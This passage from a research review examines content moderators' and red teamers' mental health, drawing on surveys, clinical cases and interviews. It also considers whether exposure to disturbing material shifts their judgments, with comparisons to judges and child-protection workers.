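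Even a well-designed version of this experiment would cover only about half an hour of exposure. Google's moderators worked with the altered images for two weeks, so a company can run a longer experiment on a live queue. Repeated test items in such a queue would be most informative if they started in a moderator's first week.

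## Surveys and clinical records of trauma and burnout

Surveys can reach people who have moderated for years, whereas experiments last minutes or weeks. But the surveys measure health rather than judgment, and most use screening questionnaires, which identify people who may have a condition without diagnosing it. In the main surveys, between about a quarter and a half of moderators scored above a cut-off for serious distress, post-traumatic stress or depression. In the one study that also included interviews, trained interviewers diagnosed PTSD in far fewer moderators.

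### Distress and daily exposure

Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and encouraged them to share the survey with colleagues. Of the 213 who started it, 167 finished. The survey contained three questionnaires. The first, the CORE-10, asks ten questions about distress over the past week and is scored from 0 to 40. A score of 10 or less counts as non-clinical, 13 or more is typical of clinical depression, and 25 or more is severe. The second, the SWEMWBS, measures wellbeing on a scale from 7 to 35, and 19.5 or less counts as low.

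The researchers wrote the third questionnaire themselves. It has 17 statements about secondary trauma, such as "I often feel sad", and no cut-off score. It can therefore show which moderators have more symptoms, but not what percentage of them have secondary trauma.

On the CORE-10, a measure of psychological distress, 47.6% of moderators scored 13 or more, and 34.6% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, which conventionally starts at 15. Wellbeing was low for 27.4% of moderators, compared with about 15% of the general population. Moderators who saw distressing content daily had more distress and secondary trauma than those who saw it less than once a month, but their wellbeing was no lower.

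Spence and DeMarco then repeated the survey among the 160 moderators at one company. Of these, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range and 33.8% scored 13 or more. For comparison, Spence and DeMarco cite a study in which 17.2% of students scored in the moderate-to-severe range. The paper's abstract rounds the 24.4% up to "over a quarter". OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia from the EU's workplace safety agency, repeats this and describes the moderators as working with extreme material, although 44% of them saw distressing content less than once a month or never.

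Distress was again linked to exposure. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored 4.7 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it less than monthly, or about two thirds of a standard deviation. They scored 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly, so the two less exposed groups hardly differed. This looks more like a jump at daily exposure than a steady rise, although researchers call it a dose-response effect.

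Of the 46 moderators who saw distressing content every day, 16 (35%) still had non-clinical scores, compared with 75 (66%) of the other 114.

Both surveys relied on moderators' own estimates of how often they saw distressing content. A distressed moderator may remember more of the day's videos as distressing, while one who has become numb may count fewer. Either error could make the link between exposure and distress look stronger than it is. Spence and colleagues tried to prevent this by defining distressing content as something the average person might find upsetting, but years of moderation could also change a moderator's idea of what upsets the average person.

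In the first survey, the link between exposure and distress stopped being statistically significant once the researchers controlled for whether moderators talked to colleagues about difficult material, heard how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. Spence and colleagues concluded that support and feedback reduce the harm. But moderators who see the worst material may also work in the least supportive teams, and distress may make people feel guilty about breaks. To show that support protects moderators, the researchers would need to find that distress rises less with exposure among those who have support.

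### PTSD and depression

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, gave standard psychiatric questionnaires to two groups of moderators. The first was 166 people recruited from contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The second was 19 people in the Seattle area, whom the researchers compared with 26 data labellers and technical support workers who did not expect to see disturbing content. Microsoft paid for the research but, according to the paper, had no role in its design, analysis or publication.

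| Condition | Questionnaire and cut-off | International moderators | US moderators | US comparison workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | PDS-5, 27.5 or more | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Depression | PHQ-9, 10 or more | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Physical symptoms such as headaches | SSS-8, 8 or more | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | AUDIT, 8 or more | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

Among the US workers, the differences in PTSD and depression were not statistically significant, and the comparison workers were the heavier drinkers.

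The paper also gives a much higher PTSD figure of 47.8% for the international moderators, which is 43 of the 90 who had been through an event that meets the diagnostic definition of trauma. Those 43 are 25.9% of the whole group, which is the better estimate of how many moderators have symptoms at this level. The event did not have to be related to work, so some of the 43 may have had symptoms from a car accident, for instance.

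Five of the 19 US moderators reached the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but interviewers diagnosed only one with current PTSD. Screening often produces a gap like this. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 moderators have PTSD, and a questionnaire gives the right answer for 80% of people with the condition and 80% of people without it. It will flag 40 of the 50 who have PTSD and 190 of the 950 who don't, so 23% will reach the cut-off although only 5% have PTSD. But with so few people interviewed, one diagnosis in 19 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about a quarter.

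The interviewers also rated the severity of PTSD symptoms, and the moderators averaged about 5 points out of 80, compared with 0.04 for the other workers. This difference is probably exaggerated, because the interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, which they identified in all 19 moderators but only one of the 26 comparison workers. The other 25 seem to have received a score of zero automatically.

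Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were eight times as likely as comparison workers to have a current mood disorder, but this estimate is based on three cases among the moderators and none among the comparison workers. Three months later, the groups no longer differed significantly in depression. Eleven of the 19 moderators had experienced major depression at some point, compared with seven of the 26 comparison workers. Nobody had assessed the moderators before they took the job, so some may have been depressed before they started.

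### Hours, workplace culture and coping

Gauthier and colleagues found no significant link between symptoms and the number of hours a day spent on distressing content. In the international group, each extra daily hour was associated with a score 0.64 points higher on the PTSD questionnaire (95% confidence interval −0.64 to 1.91). The study does not rule out a substantial effect, because if the true figure were near the upper end of that interval, someone who did five more hours a day would score almost 10 points higher.

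The result is compatible with the earlier surveys, which mainly found a difference between moderators who saw distressing content every day and those who saw it less often. Gauthier's international moderators spent an average of three hours a day viewing such content, so most of them probably saw it daily. Her team was therefore comparing heavier with lighter daily exposure. The researchers noted that employers' limits on hours left little variation to study.

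Their analysis may also have underestimated the effect of disturbing videos on PTSD, because it adjusted for how much distress moderators felt about their intrusive memories of work. If the videos cause PTSD partly by leaving people with distressing memories, this adjustment removes part of the effect.

The study also measured workplace culture. Participants rated 13 statements such as "Wellness is part of my company's culture", for a total score from 13 to 91. Those who rated their workplace 20 points lower scored about 2 or 3 points higher on the 27-point depression scale. Workplace culture had no clear link with PTSD, and it did not predict either condition three months later. The link with depression may arise because depressed people judge their employer more harshly, even if the culture had no effect on them.

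How moderators coped predicted their symptoms more consistently. Avoidant coping means trying not to deal with a problem, for example by drinking or giving up. International moderators who used it more had more symptoms of PTSD and depression, and in the US group it predicted symptoms of both three months later. Frequent negative thoughts, such as "I'm a loser", were an even stronger predictor.

But the follow-up does not show that avoidant coping or negative thoughts made anyone worse. The researchers do not appear to have adjusted for the symptoms people already had at the start, and someone who is depressed and drinking in March may well still be depressed and drinking in June. Thinking of oneself as a loser is also close to being a symptom of depression, so the two would be expected to occur together. The follow-up analysis also combined the moderators with the comparison workers, so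 its results may not be specific to moderation.

Spence and DeMarco also found more distress among moderators who used avoidant coping, and less among those who tackled problems directly. Their paper is contradictory about emotion-focused coping, such as seeking comfort from other people. They first link it to lower distress and then, in the same paragraph, to higher distress.

### Burnout and the TaskUs programme

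It is difficult to say how many moderators have burnout. Gonzalez and Matias (2024) explain in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* that the World Health Organization treats burnout as a workplace phenomenon rather than a medical condition. Researchers designed burnout scales to study jobs and groups of workers, not to identify burnout in individuals. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether moderators' scores rise over time.

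*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, the outsourcing company that also took part in the study of accuracy prompts. The company offered them a resilience programme during working hours, with sessions on subjects such as teamwork and calming the nervous system. All the authors worked for TaskUs, and the study had no control group.

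The company surveyed moderators over 18 months, but at the last measurement they had been in the job for an average of only 13.6 months, and only 131 took part. They answered the ProQOL, which measures burnout and secondary traumatic stress on separate scales from 10 to 50, where 22 or less counts as low.

Among the 131 moderators, average burnout rose from 16.9 at about two months in the job to 18.0 at the last measurement. The increase was small (0.20 standard deviations) but statistically significant, and the average stayed within the low range. Secondary traumatic stress rose from 20.2 to 21.2, but not significantly. The moderators' satisfaction from helping people fell slightly.

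Savio and colleagues suggested that the programme had helped to keep secondary traumatic stress stable. The programme may have helped, but TaskUs also gives applicants a psychological test before hiring them, and people who pass it might have stayed well anyway. Savio and colleagues also compared their results with the higher distress in other studies of moderators. Some of those studies used different questionnaires, such as the CORE-10 in Spence's surveys, and scores from different questionnaires cannot be compared.

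The authors argued that denying the programme to a control group would be unethical. They proposed comparing different programmes, or different amounts of the same one, so that every moderator would get some support. Such a study could show which version works better, but not how moderators would have fared without a programme.

People who missed the last survey also seem to have been more burned out than those who completed it. At about eight months, average burnout was 18.7 for all 311 moderators and 17.7 for the 131 who later completed the last survey. The other 180 must have averaged about 19.4, and this 1.7-point gap is larger than the rise in burnout that the study measured. Some of the 180 had not worked at TaskUs long enough to reach the last survey, and the researchers did not know how many had quit.

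The questionnaires may not suit moderators. The ProQOL has questions about how respondents feel about the people they help, whom moderators never meet. Some versions of the Maslach Burnout Inventory, the best-known burnout scale, have similar questions. Gonzalez and Matias cite a meta-analysis of the Inventory's general version in which only a third of validation studies showed sufficient internal consistency, meaning that answers to questions meant to measure the same thing agreed closely enough.

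The newer Burnout Assessment Tool may be more useful for research on judgment because it includes questions about cognitive impairment. A moderator who reports trouble concentrating might also be worse at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. But people can misjudge their own concentration, so a researcher would still have to check the moderator's decisions.

### Why prevalence is hard to measure

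According to OSHwiki, there are no official statistics on the number of content moderators worldwide, and platforms rarely disclose how many they use. Researchers therefore have no complete list to sample randomly from. They often depend for access on companies that have reasons to keep unflattering results private. Spence and DeMarco could not share their data because the company did not want them to.

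Anonymous online surveys reach moderators without going through their employer, but the respondents are self-selected. Traumatized moderators may be especially keen to answer, which could be one reason Spence's first survey found more distress than the second. The two groups also differed in age, sex, location and time in the job, so self-selection may not explain the gap.

Even a good response rate leaves a lot of uncertainty. The company in the second survey had about 200 moderators, and 39 of the 160 who answered scored in the moderate-to-severe range. The true figure for the company could be anywhere from about 20%, if none of the 40 or so who didn't answer were in that range, to about 40%, if all of them were.

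Clinical records probably miss many cases. OSHwiki notes that confidentiality rules and stigma can stop moderators from seeking help. Pendse and colleagues describe contract moderators who lacked adequate health benefits, and others who avoided counselling because they feared traumatizing the counsellor. Gonzalez and Matias add that people may resist a diagnosis if it could affect their job.

Researchers also can't easily compare moderators' mental health across countries. Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 studies that tested mental health scales in related professions, and found that only one of 12 scales, a general wellbeing index, had been tested in as wide a range of countries and languages as moderators work in. If moderators in Manila score higher on a distress scale than moderators in Dublin, they may be more distressed or may understand the questions differently.

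Some scales could create an apparent dose-response effect because they partly measure exposure itself. The Vicarious Trauma Scale, for example, includes questions about whether a person's job involves distressing material. A moderator in a graphic queue would score higher on those questions even without symptoms. The scale in Spence's surveys should largely avoid this problem because it covers thoughts, emotions and intrusions.

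Survivor bias, the error that arises when the worst affected moderators leave, is harder to correct for. Suppose 100 people start moderating and 30 become seriously distressed in the first year. If 20 of those 30 leave, along with 10 of the other 70, then 70 people remain, of whom 10 are distressed. A survey of moderators with a year's experience would give a rate of 14%, although 30% of those who started had become distressed.

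In the first of Spence's surveys, moderators with more time in the job were no more distressed than newer ones. Spence and colleagues noted that moderators report becoming desensitized, but also that those affected may have left. Departures can similarly distort comparisons between the decisions of experienced and new moderators.

Researchers would learn more by following the same people from their first day, especially if they also contacted those who quit. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) notes that such long-term studies of moderators are still scarce.

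### Diagnoses, allegations and rulings

*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the few published clinical cases, from Barcelona. A 35-year-old woman with no psychiatric history developed PTSD after five years as a moderator. Her work included viewing material that showed sexual assault and child abuse. For a year she had panic attacks every day, along with nightmares and intrusive images. She was intensely afraid for her son's safety and avoided contact with him. Therapy and an antidepressant helped somewhat, but most of her symptoms persisted.

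Her fears matched what she had seen, so it is plausible that the job caused her illness. She also avoided her own son, which looks like fear generalization. But a single case cannot show how common such reactions are, and Martinez-Sadurni and colleagues did not report whether her decisions at work had changed.

In a court case in Kenya, moderators filed PTSD diagnoses for more than 140 people. A diagnosis is stronger evidence of illness than a questionnaire score, but it does not establish that an employer is to blame. The number is also weak evidence of how common PTSD is among moderators, because people who are ill are more likely to join a lawsuit.

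In 2020, Facebook settled a case in which moderators accused it of failing to protect them from psychological injury, so the court did not rule on whether the accusation was true. A Spanish court did find that a moderator's mental health condition was due to work, according to Spence and DeMarco. AI data workers made claims of psychological harm in 2025 and 2026, but these are allegations unless a court upholds them.

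### Symptoms and the accuracy of decisions

None of these surveys, clinical records or cases compares moderators' symptoms with the accuracy of their decisions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that slower reactions and lower efficiency could be warning signs of stress during a shift, but they did not test this.

A total PTSD score would be a poor guide to a moderator's threshold because it combines numbness and hypervigilance, which could move the threshold in opposite directions. Separate scores for each group of symptoms would be more informative.

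Companies could do this research more easily than universities, because they already check moderators' decisions and some also survey their health. But moderators might answer less honestly if they knew someone would compare their symptoms with their performance. TaskUs promised participants that their answers would not affect their employment or performance targets. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, 31% of moderators had at least some concern about the confidentiality of the company's wellbeing service, and those who did were more distressed.

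An outside research team could reduce this worry by using code numbers instead of names to match moderators' health records with their decision records, and by never showing the company individual results. The team would need to know how often each moderator missed violations and how often they wrongly flagged content, not just their overall accuracy score.

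## What moderators and red teamers say about their own reactions

The health surveys did not ask moderators whether they now react to the material or judge it differently, but interviewers can. Many moderators say they feel less than they once did, and many say they see danger in ordinary life. Hardly any say they judge posts differently. In the three most detailed interview studies, only one person clearly said so, and the researchers did not report whether this person had become stricter or more lenient.

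### The interviews

Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023) interviewed eleven people who moderated CSAM full-time for companies or hotlines for *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators*. The interviewees came from eight countries, including Brazil, India and the Netherlands, and spoke for about an hour each. *Content Moderators’ Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online* (Spence, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) describes how moderators cope. It appears to draw on the same eleven interviewees, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

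For *Beyond Content Exposure* (2026), Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues interviewed 15 African moderators. Five were moderating TikTok at the time, five had moderated it in the past and five had moderated for Meta. All 15 had answered a survey of 134 moderators, whose average distress score was about twice that of the moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey. The researchers chose interviewees partly for how detailed their survey answers were, which may have favoured people with a lot to say about being harmed.

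For AURA, Zhang and colleagues interviewed seven people who did red teaming, among 22 content workers in all.

A fourth study, *Content Moderator Startle Response* (Bharucha, Steiger and colleagues, 2022), gathered accounts from 78 moderators in their first six months on the job. Of these, 38 worked for TaskUs in the Philippines and 40 for Sutherland, another outsourcing company, in Estonia. The study was qualitative, so "startle" refers to how moderators described their first reactions, not to a measured reflex.

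None of these samples is random. Steiger and colleagues warn that the people journalists interview may have more symptoms than moderators in general, and the same could be true of people who volunteer for academic interviews. Moderators who take part in a study at their own company may play down their symptoms.

The table shows what interviewees and survey respondents said in the three more detailed studies. The numbers are minimums, because researchers publish only some of what they hear.

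| Study | Feeling less | Seeing threat in daily life | Judging posts differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spence and colleagues | Common | Common, mainly concerning children | No account |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | At least three people | At least three people | No account |
| Zhang and colleagues | At least three people | At least two people | One person |

### "I feel less"

The CSAM moderators described being shocked at first, then learning over a few months to shut down their emotions. One said that colleagues seemed to turn into robots. Another tried to think of the material as something like a TV series to avoid remembering that the people in it were real.

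A moderator who deliberately avoids thinking about the child is holding back a reaction, whereas desensitization weakens the reaction itself. Spence and colleagues treat desensitization as the extreme end of the same process, but the difference could matter for decisions. Moderators who hold back a feeling may still know how bad the material is and could let the feeling return, while those whose reaction has faded may have lost a cue they used to rely on.

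Two of the African moderators described something closer to dissociation, a sense of being cut off from oneself or one's surroundings. Mahdi (the names are pseudonyms) said he was "in another self" at work. Nathan said a person lying injured on the road could seem funny and unreal, which he saw as a way of coping.

Samuel, who had moderated for Meta, told Abdelkadir and colleagues that terrible things had become normal to him, and that they "should never be normal to anybody". If other moderators are like him, their feelings can fade while their moral standards stay the same. But such a general principle is weak evidence that his own standards haven't changed, because he could hold it and still find a borderline fight video milder than he once did.

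The numbness is also uneven. One CSAM moderator had adjusted to most of the work but still could not cope with bestiality, because of their own dog. Steiger and colleagues quote an unnamed researcher who had built up an "emotional shield" but still suffered from labelling disturbing data. Even ordinary news articles gave nightmares to some people who annotated them for the Linguistic Data Consortium, an American organization that supplies language data. An experimenter who tested such people on only one kind of content could draw the wrong conclusion about their reactions to other kinds.

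### Numbness as a skill and as an injury

Moderators and their employers often regard numbness as part of being good at the job. Bharucha and colleagues looked for ways to help newcomers get used to disturbing content, and concluded that it was important to be open with them and prepare them. Workers in the AURA study named resilience as a job requirement. A moderator who is too upset to watch a video to the end can't judge it well, so some numbness may improve decisions.

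Staying emotionally involved can cause problems too. One of the CSAM moderators could not keep a distance from the victims and felt responsible for making sure that a child "wasn't on his own" in the trauma, even years later. Spence and colleagues say that moderators like this looked at more of the material than they had to. This might help them notice more evidence, but it also increases their exposure.

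Yet a couple of the eleven wondered whether being able to do the work meant that something was wrong with them. One respondent to the AURA survey reported feeling less empathy and compassion. Spence and colleagues call desensitization "perhaps an adaptive response" but later list it among the negative symptoms of PTSD. Both descriptions can be right, because the numbness helps during a shift but does harm if it continues at home. Neither description is evidence about the moderator's threshold.

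Pendse and colleagues describe an ideal in which moderators keep an emotional distance from the content during work hours and strengthen their normal reactions to distressing events in daily life. They take this idea from a 2022 paper by Miriah Steiger and others on a resilience programme for moderators. This is advice and doesn't show that moderators achieve the ideal.

Some moderators try to keep the work separate from their home lives. The CSAM moderators described stopping work half an hour before they left the building, or using the commute to mark the end of the day. But several also had intrusive thoughts of abuse images during sex with their partners.

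By contrast, the African interviewees said the effects became worse after they quit because they no longer had the coping mechanisms they had developed for work. This is consistent with the survey, in which former TikTok moderators were more distressed than current ones. However, the most distressed moderators may also have been the most likely to leave.

If the separation did work, it could mislead the moderator. Someone who still cries at a sad film may conclude that the job has not dulled them, but the reactions that matter for their decisions are the ones they have while moderating.

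### "I see threat everywhere"

Moderators' fears tend to match what they have reviewed. Those who had seen CSAM worried about children, and a couple avoided being around them, especially when a child might get upset. A couple of the women had become suspicious of men in general. Pauline, who had moderated videos of violence against women for Meta, stopped taking evening walks and using Uber. Jelani, another former Meta moderator, was afraid of blood and of dying in a road accident, and had become very protective of his young daughter.

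In a 2022 study by Jereza, quoted by Spence and colleagues, a hate speech moderator described scanning any white man with a tattoo for hate symbols. The moderator hated this habit but kept doing it, despite knowing that tattoos were so common in the city that they meant almost nothing.

This pattern looks more like learned fear than general hypervigilance. If the same fears affected decisions, a CSAM moderator might become stricter about harmless family videos but not about insults. No moderator describes this happening in the published accounts.

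Moderators who sound fearful may sometimes be well informed. One CSAM moderator warned an aunt to pay more attention even when her child was playing a simple game. Someone who has seen how abusers reach children may be right to worry more than others, and could be better than a newcomer at spotting real signs of abuse. Interviews can't show whether moderators know more about abuse or have just become quicker to suspect it, because nobody checks whether their suspicions are correct.

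One participant in the AURA study felt both hardened and hypersensitive, a combination that appears in some people with PTSD. Another could no longer watch programmes, or even listen to podcasts, involving crimes against children or severe violence. The 67 survey respondents, however, rated the frequency of their nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts at an average of 2.6 on a seven-point scale, which Zhang and colleagues describe as rare.

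### Playing the attacker

Red teamers have an additional reason for distress, because they help create the material. Zhang and colleagues found that the better red teamers were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves, but did not report how many of the seven felt this way. One participant described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talked, then bringing that language back to the team.

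Pendse and colleagues argue that red teaming can injure people differently from reviewing disturbing content. They did no new interviews and based their argument on research into other kinds of work. For example, American veterans who had killed someone in war had more PTSD symptoms than those who had not, even after researchers accounted for their exposure to violence. Taking part in violence therefore seems to add to the harm of seeing it.

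One explanation for this distress is moral injury, the guilt and shame that follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. Another is that people suffer when who they seem to be differs from who they think they ought to be. A moderator who removes a racist post can feel that they are on the right side, while a red teamer who has just talked a chatbot into writing one may wonder what being good at this means about their character.

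Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment to answer the objection that nobody gets hurt when a chatbot misbehaves. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman and showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she was not real. The reaction was weaker when she communicated only by text, but it did not disappear. However, stress during an experiment does not show lasting injury.

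Actors are a closer comparison to red teamers, since both know they are pretending. Some actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms. Others had trouble telling their characters' thoughts from their own. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers could use "de-roling", the routines that help actors step out of a part, but nobody appears to have tested this on red teamers.

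The evidence is mixed. Red teamers in Anthropic's early project felt positive about the task. In the AURA workshops, 14 content workers voted on problems the researchers had identified, and moral injury was one of the three they agreed with least. That vote is weak evidence about red teaming because only one participant identified as an AI tester.

Red teamers who feel guilty about an output might rate it as more severe because they feel responsible for it, or as less severe because they would rather not have caused something terrible. Studying how extremists talk could also make red teamers better at telling harmful content from harmless content, by teaching them to recognize coded language that others miss. These are guesses, since neither Zhang and colleagues nor Pendse and colleagues compared red teamers' ratings before and after the work.

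### "I judge differently"

Only one person, AURA interviewee P13, made a clear statement about judgment, saying that becoming hardened to harmful content "can cloud" it. This could mean that hardened people judge content harmful only when it is more severe, or that they are less able to tell harmful content from harmless content. P13 also preferred to see images without filters to understand the context, and so may have thought about accuracy more than most.

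Some moderators also report changes in their beliefs. Pendse and colleagues describe moderators who adopted the fringe views they were reviewing, citing a 2019 investigation by the journalist Casey Newton in The Verge, among other sources. Steiger and colleagues also say that moderators found their belief systems altered, but they too rely on Newton's reporting. Lin and colleagues found that professional moderators gave more credence to false claims they had already seen at work, which makes these accounts harder to dismiss as a few odd cases.

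Pendse and colleagues and Steiger and colleagues relay accounts of moderators whose beliefs changed, but they don't report those moderators' decisions, so the accounts don't show whether anyone left up posts expressing those beliefs. Spence and colleagues raise, as a question for future research, whether people who moderate hate speech come to agree with it.

Cynicism is also a change in judgment, but about people rather than posts. The CSAM moderators said the job had made them see the world as darker and distrust others. In theory, a cynical moderator might assume the worst about an ambiguous joke and remove it, or decide that everyone talks like that and leave it up.

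Interviewees may have said so little about changes in their decisions because interviewers did not ask. Spence and colleagues asked about the role, the effects of the material, coping, other sources of stress, other people's views of the job and the pandemic. Zhang and colleagues covered how people did their work and how it affected their wellbeing, and Abdelkadir and colleagues concentrated on mental health. Changed decisions were not a main topic in any of the three studies, so the lack of comment is not evidence that decisions stayed the same.

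### Why moderators may not notice a shift

Even when asked directly, raters might not be able to say reliably whether their judgments have changed. Suppose the rater in the earlier example reviews 1,000 items a day, and their criterion rises steadily from 1.0 to 1.5 over 500 working days. By the end, they decide about one item in ten differently than they would have at the start. But from one day to the next, only about one decision in 5,000 changes, or roughly one a week. The posts are nearly always new, so the rater can rarely compare today's decision with an earlier one on the same post.

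People also have trouble noticing their own mistakes. A moderator who wrongly leaves a post up usually moves on to the next one and never hears about it. Moderators who notice that they are removing less can attribute this to a policy change or a milder queue rather than to a change in their own judgment, and sometimes they will be right.

People seem to have trouble noticing changes even in their feelings, which should be easier to observe than a threshold. Some of the CSAM moderators said that the job did not affect them, but when the interviewers asked more, they always described some difficulty, past or present. A couple could see effects only in other people. Another said that the work affects the imagination "in ways that you can't quantify".

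Moderators also can't infer their threshold from their feelings. The parents who watched justified gun violence became more lenient even as they became more upset. So P13, who noticed a loss of feeling and assumed that their judgment had suffered too, could be wrong.

Moderators also have reasons to keep quiet about their reactions. Many have signed non-disclosure agreements, and admitting to clouded judgment could make them seem unable to do the job. Several of the African interviewees believed that company counsellors told managers what moderators had said to them.

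Colleagues might give more reliable accounts, since they sometimes see changes that the person misses. But if they have worked through the same queue, their judgments may have shifted too. A researcher could instead show moderators borderline posts from their first month and ask how they would decide each one now and how they think they decided it then. Comparing their current decisions with the company's records would measure drift, as long as they applied the old policy. Comparing their remembered decisions with the records would show how much of that drift they had noticed.

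## Field studies of other people who judge disturbing material

Researchers have studied judges' decisions using years of court records, and have tested social workers, nurses and therapists on cases from their own fields. In most of these studies, people who had dealt with more serious material judged a given case to be milder. But only the studies of judges deal convincingly with the possibility that experienced people differ from newcomers for reasons other than exposure.

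### Judges and their earlier cases

Leibovitch (2016), in *Relative Judgments*, studied judges in Pennsylvania, where courts assign criminal cases at random. Judges in the same court get similar caseloads in the long run, but a new judge may by chance get mostly serious or mostly minor cases in the first few months. Leibovitch paired newly elected judges who started in the same district and year, one with more serious early cases than the other. After about three months, the two caseloads became equally serious, and she compared the sentences the judges gave from then on.

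*Punishing on a Curve* (Leibovitch, 2017) reports that judges who had started with milder cases gave sentences two months longer, on average, than judges who had started with serious ones. That is a large difference, given that the average sentence was eight months. The difference shrank as the judges heard more cases and disappeared after about six months. The two groups had similar backgrounds and political affiliations, so selection is unlikely to explain the result.

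Leibovitch concluded that judges compare each case with the others they have seen. She did not measure their emotions, so she could not rule out that some judges gave shorter sentences because they had become numb to serious crime. The study also had no comparison group of judges with an ordinary early caseload, so it can't show whether serious cases made some judges more lenient or minor cases made the others stricter.

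A single terrible case can have the opposite effect. Srinivasan (2023), in *Judicial Scarring*, analysed 117,915 felony sentences by 56 judges in Cook County, Illinois. In the ten days after sentencing someone for first-degree murder, judges gave other defendants an extra 97 days in prison, or 13% of the average sentence. Srinivasan estimated this by comparing the judges' sentences with their own earlier ones and with those of colleagues in the same courthouse who had not just sentenced a murderer. The effect seemed to fade over about 40 days.

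Contrast theory predicts the reverse, since a burglary should seem mild after a murder. The increase was 186 days larger for defendants of the same race as the murderer, which looks more like fear generalization. Srinivasan thought these defendants reminded the judges of the murderer, but could not rule out that the judges were angry or afraid.

The main rival explanation is that judges postponed their more serious cases until after the murder sentencing. Srinivasan controlled for the class of felony, and courts usually schedule sentencing hearings weeks or months ahead, but serious charges were slightly more common in the ten days after a murder sentence. He also treated all the sentences as independent, which may make the effect look more certain than it is.

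The two findings may be compatible. Months of serious cases could change what a judge considers normal, while one recent murder could stay vivid for a few weeks. A moderator could likewise be both numb and on guard.

Srinivasan also cites a 2016 study by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, who found that the order of cases affected asylum judges' decisions. They attributed this to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that after one outcome the opposite is due. Judges would produce the same pattern if they compared each case with the one before it. The study does not address how hearing accounts of persecution for years affects judges.

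### Prosecutors, police and doctors

Leibovitch's 2017 article also reviews several studies that found junior prosecutors were harsher than senior ones. The junior prosecutors insisted more often on the most serious charge and offered longer sentences in plea bargains. In interviews, prosecutors said they had softened over time, especially as they moved on to worse felonies. They may have become used to crime, but they may also have learned which charges would fail in court.

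Police in high-crime areas were more tolerant of prostitution and drug offences than police elsewhere. Leibovitch acknowledges that this could be a sensible use of limited time, but the researchers who observed these officers thought the officers' views of the crimes had also changed.

Homicide detectives became hardened to killings but also drew finer distinctions between them. So a person can react less to disturbing material and still get better at telling cases apart. A moderator who has watched thousands of fights may find most of them unremarkable and still recognize one that is about to turn fatal sooner than a newcomer would.

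Leibovitch also describes a 1934 study in which doctors examined 389 children to see whether they needed their tonsils out. Researchers sent the children whom the first doctor cleared to a second doctor, and those whom the second cleared to a third. Each doctor judged that about half of the children they saw needed the operation. The doctors may have been comparing the children with each other, or they may have been close to guessing. If they were comparing, the result resembles the laboratory finding that people widen a category when clear examples become rare.

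### Child-protection workers

Very few studies have measured both people's trauma and their judgments. One is *The influence of clinicians' previous trauma exposure on their assessment* (Regehr, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2010), in which 96 child-protection workers interviewed actors who played parents, then assessed the risk to the child on standard forms from Ontario. Workers who had experienced more traumatic events at work, or had more post-traumatic symptoms, were less likely to conclude that the child was at risk. Their age and education made no difference.

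The finding may be fragile. The year before, in *Assessing Children's Risk of Abuse* (Regehr, Shlonsky and colleagues, 2009), the same team described a very similar study of 94 workers, perhaps largely the same people. They reported that post-traumatic symptoms were "not generally associated" with how risky the workers thought a case was. The workers filled in more than one form, so the link may have appeared on some measures but not others.

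Many of these workers had also been in danger. In the 2009 report, 62% had been threatened and 21% had been assaulted, while 14% had dealt with the death of a child from maltreatment. A worker who has been attacked by a parent might avoid judging a child to be at risk because that would mean another confrontation. Moderators rarely face such a threat from the people whose posts they remove, so a similar result among them would need a different explanation.

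Stress during the interview may have the opposite effect. *Effects of Professional Experience on Child Maltreatment Risk Assessments* (Fleming, Biggart and Beckett, 2014) cites a 2012 study by LeBlanc, Regehr and others in which workers rated the risk higher if the parent had been confrontational, though the case details were the same. But a confrontational parent may be more dangerous, so the workers could have been responding to evidence rather than to their own stress. Regehr and LeBlanc wrote in *PTSD, Acute Stress, Performance and Decision-Making in Emergency Service Workers* (2017) that the effect of traumatic stress on performance in such jobs was still uncertain.

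Fleming and his colleagues compared 40 British social workers with 105 social work students. Each participant assessed a written case of possible physical abuse, sexual abuse or neglect. The social workers rated the risk lower overall, and more experienced social workers rated it lower than less experienced ones of the same age. The social workers and students differed most clearly in how worried they felt and how severe they thought the harm would be, but did not differ significantly in how likely they thought harm was. Asked which kind of maltreatment troubled them most, 79% of the students and 38% of the social workers chose sexual abuse.

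Professional experience was associated with lower severity ratings, but every participant said that the case needed following up, presumably because the cases were clear enough that nobody would ignore them.

Experience may affect a more drastic decision, whether to remove a child from home. *Child welfare attitudes risk assessments and intervention recommendations* (2020) cites research in which experienced workers were less likely to recommend removal, but reports that the evidence on how workers' personal characteristics affect their decisions is not entirely consistent.

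### Less sensitive or better calibrated

Fleming and his colleagues could not say whether the social workers or the students were closer to the truth, because the cases were invented. They thought experience probably made people more objective, but did not rule out numbing.

A researcher needs cases with known outcomes to decide between these explanations. Suppose 20 of 100 children are in serious danger. A student flags 50 children, including 18 of the 20. One experienced worker flags 30, including 17 of the 20, and another flags 30, including 15 of the 20.

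| | Children in danger caught | Safe children wrongly flagged | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 18 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 1.5 |
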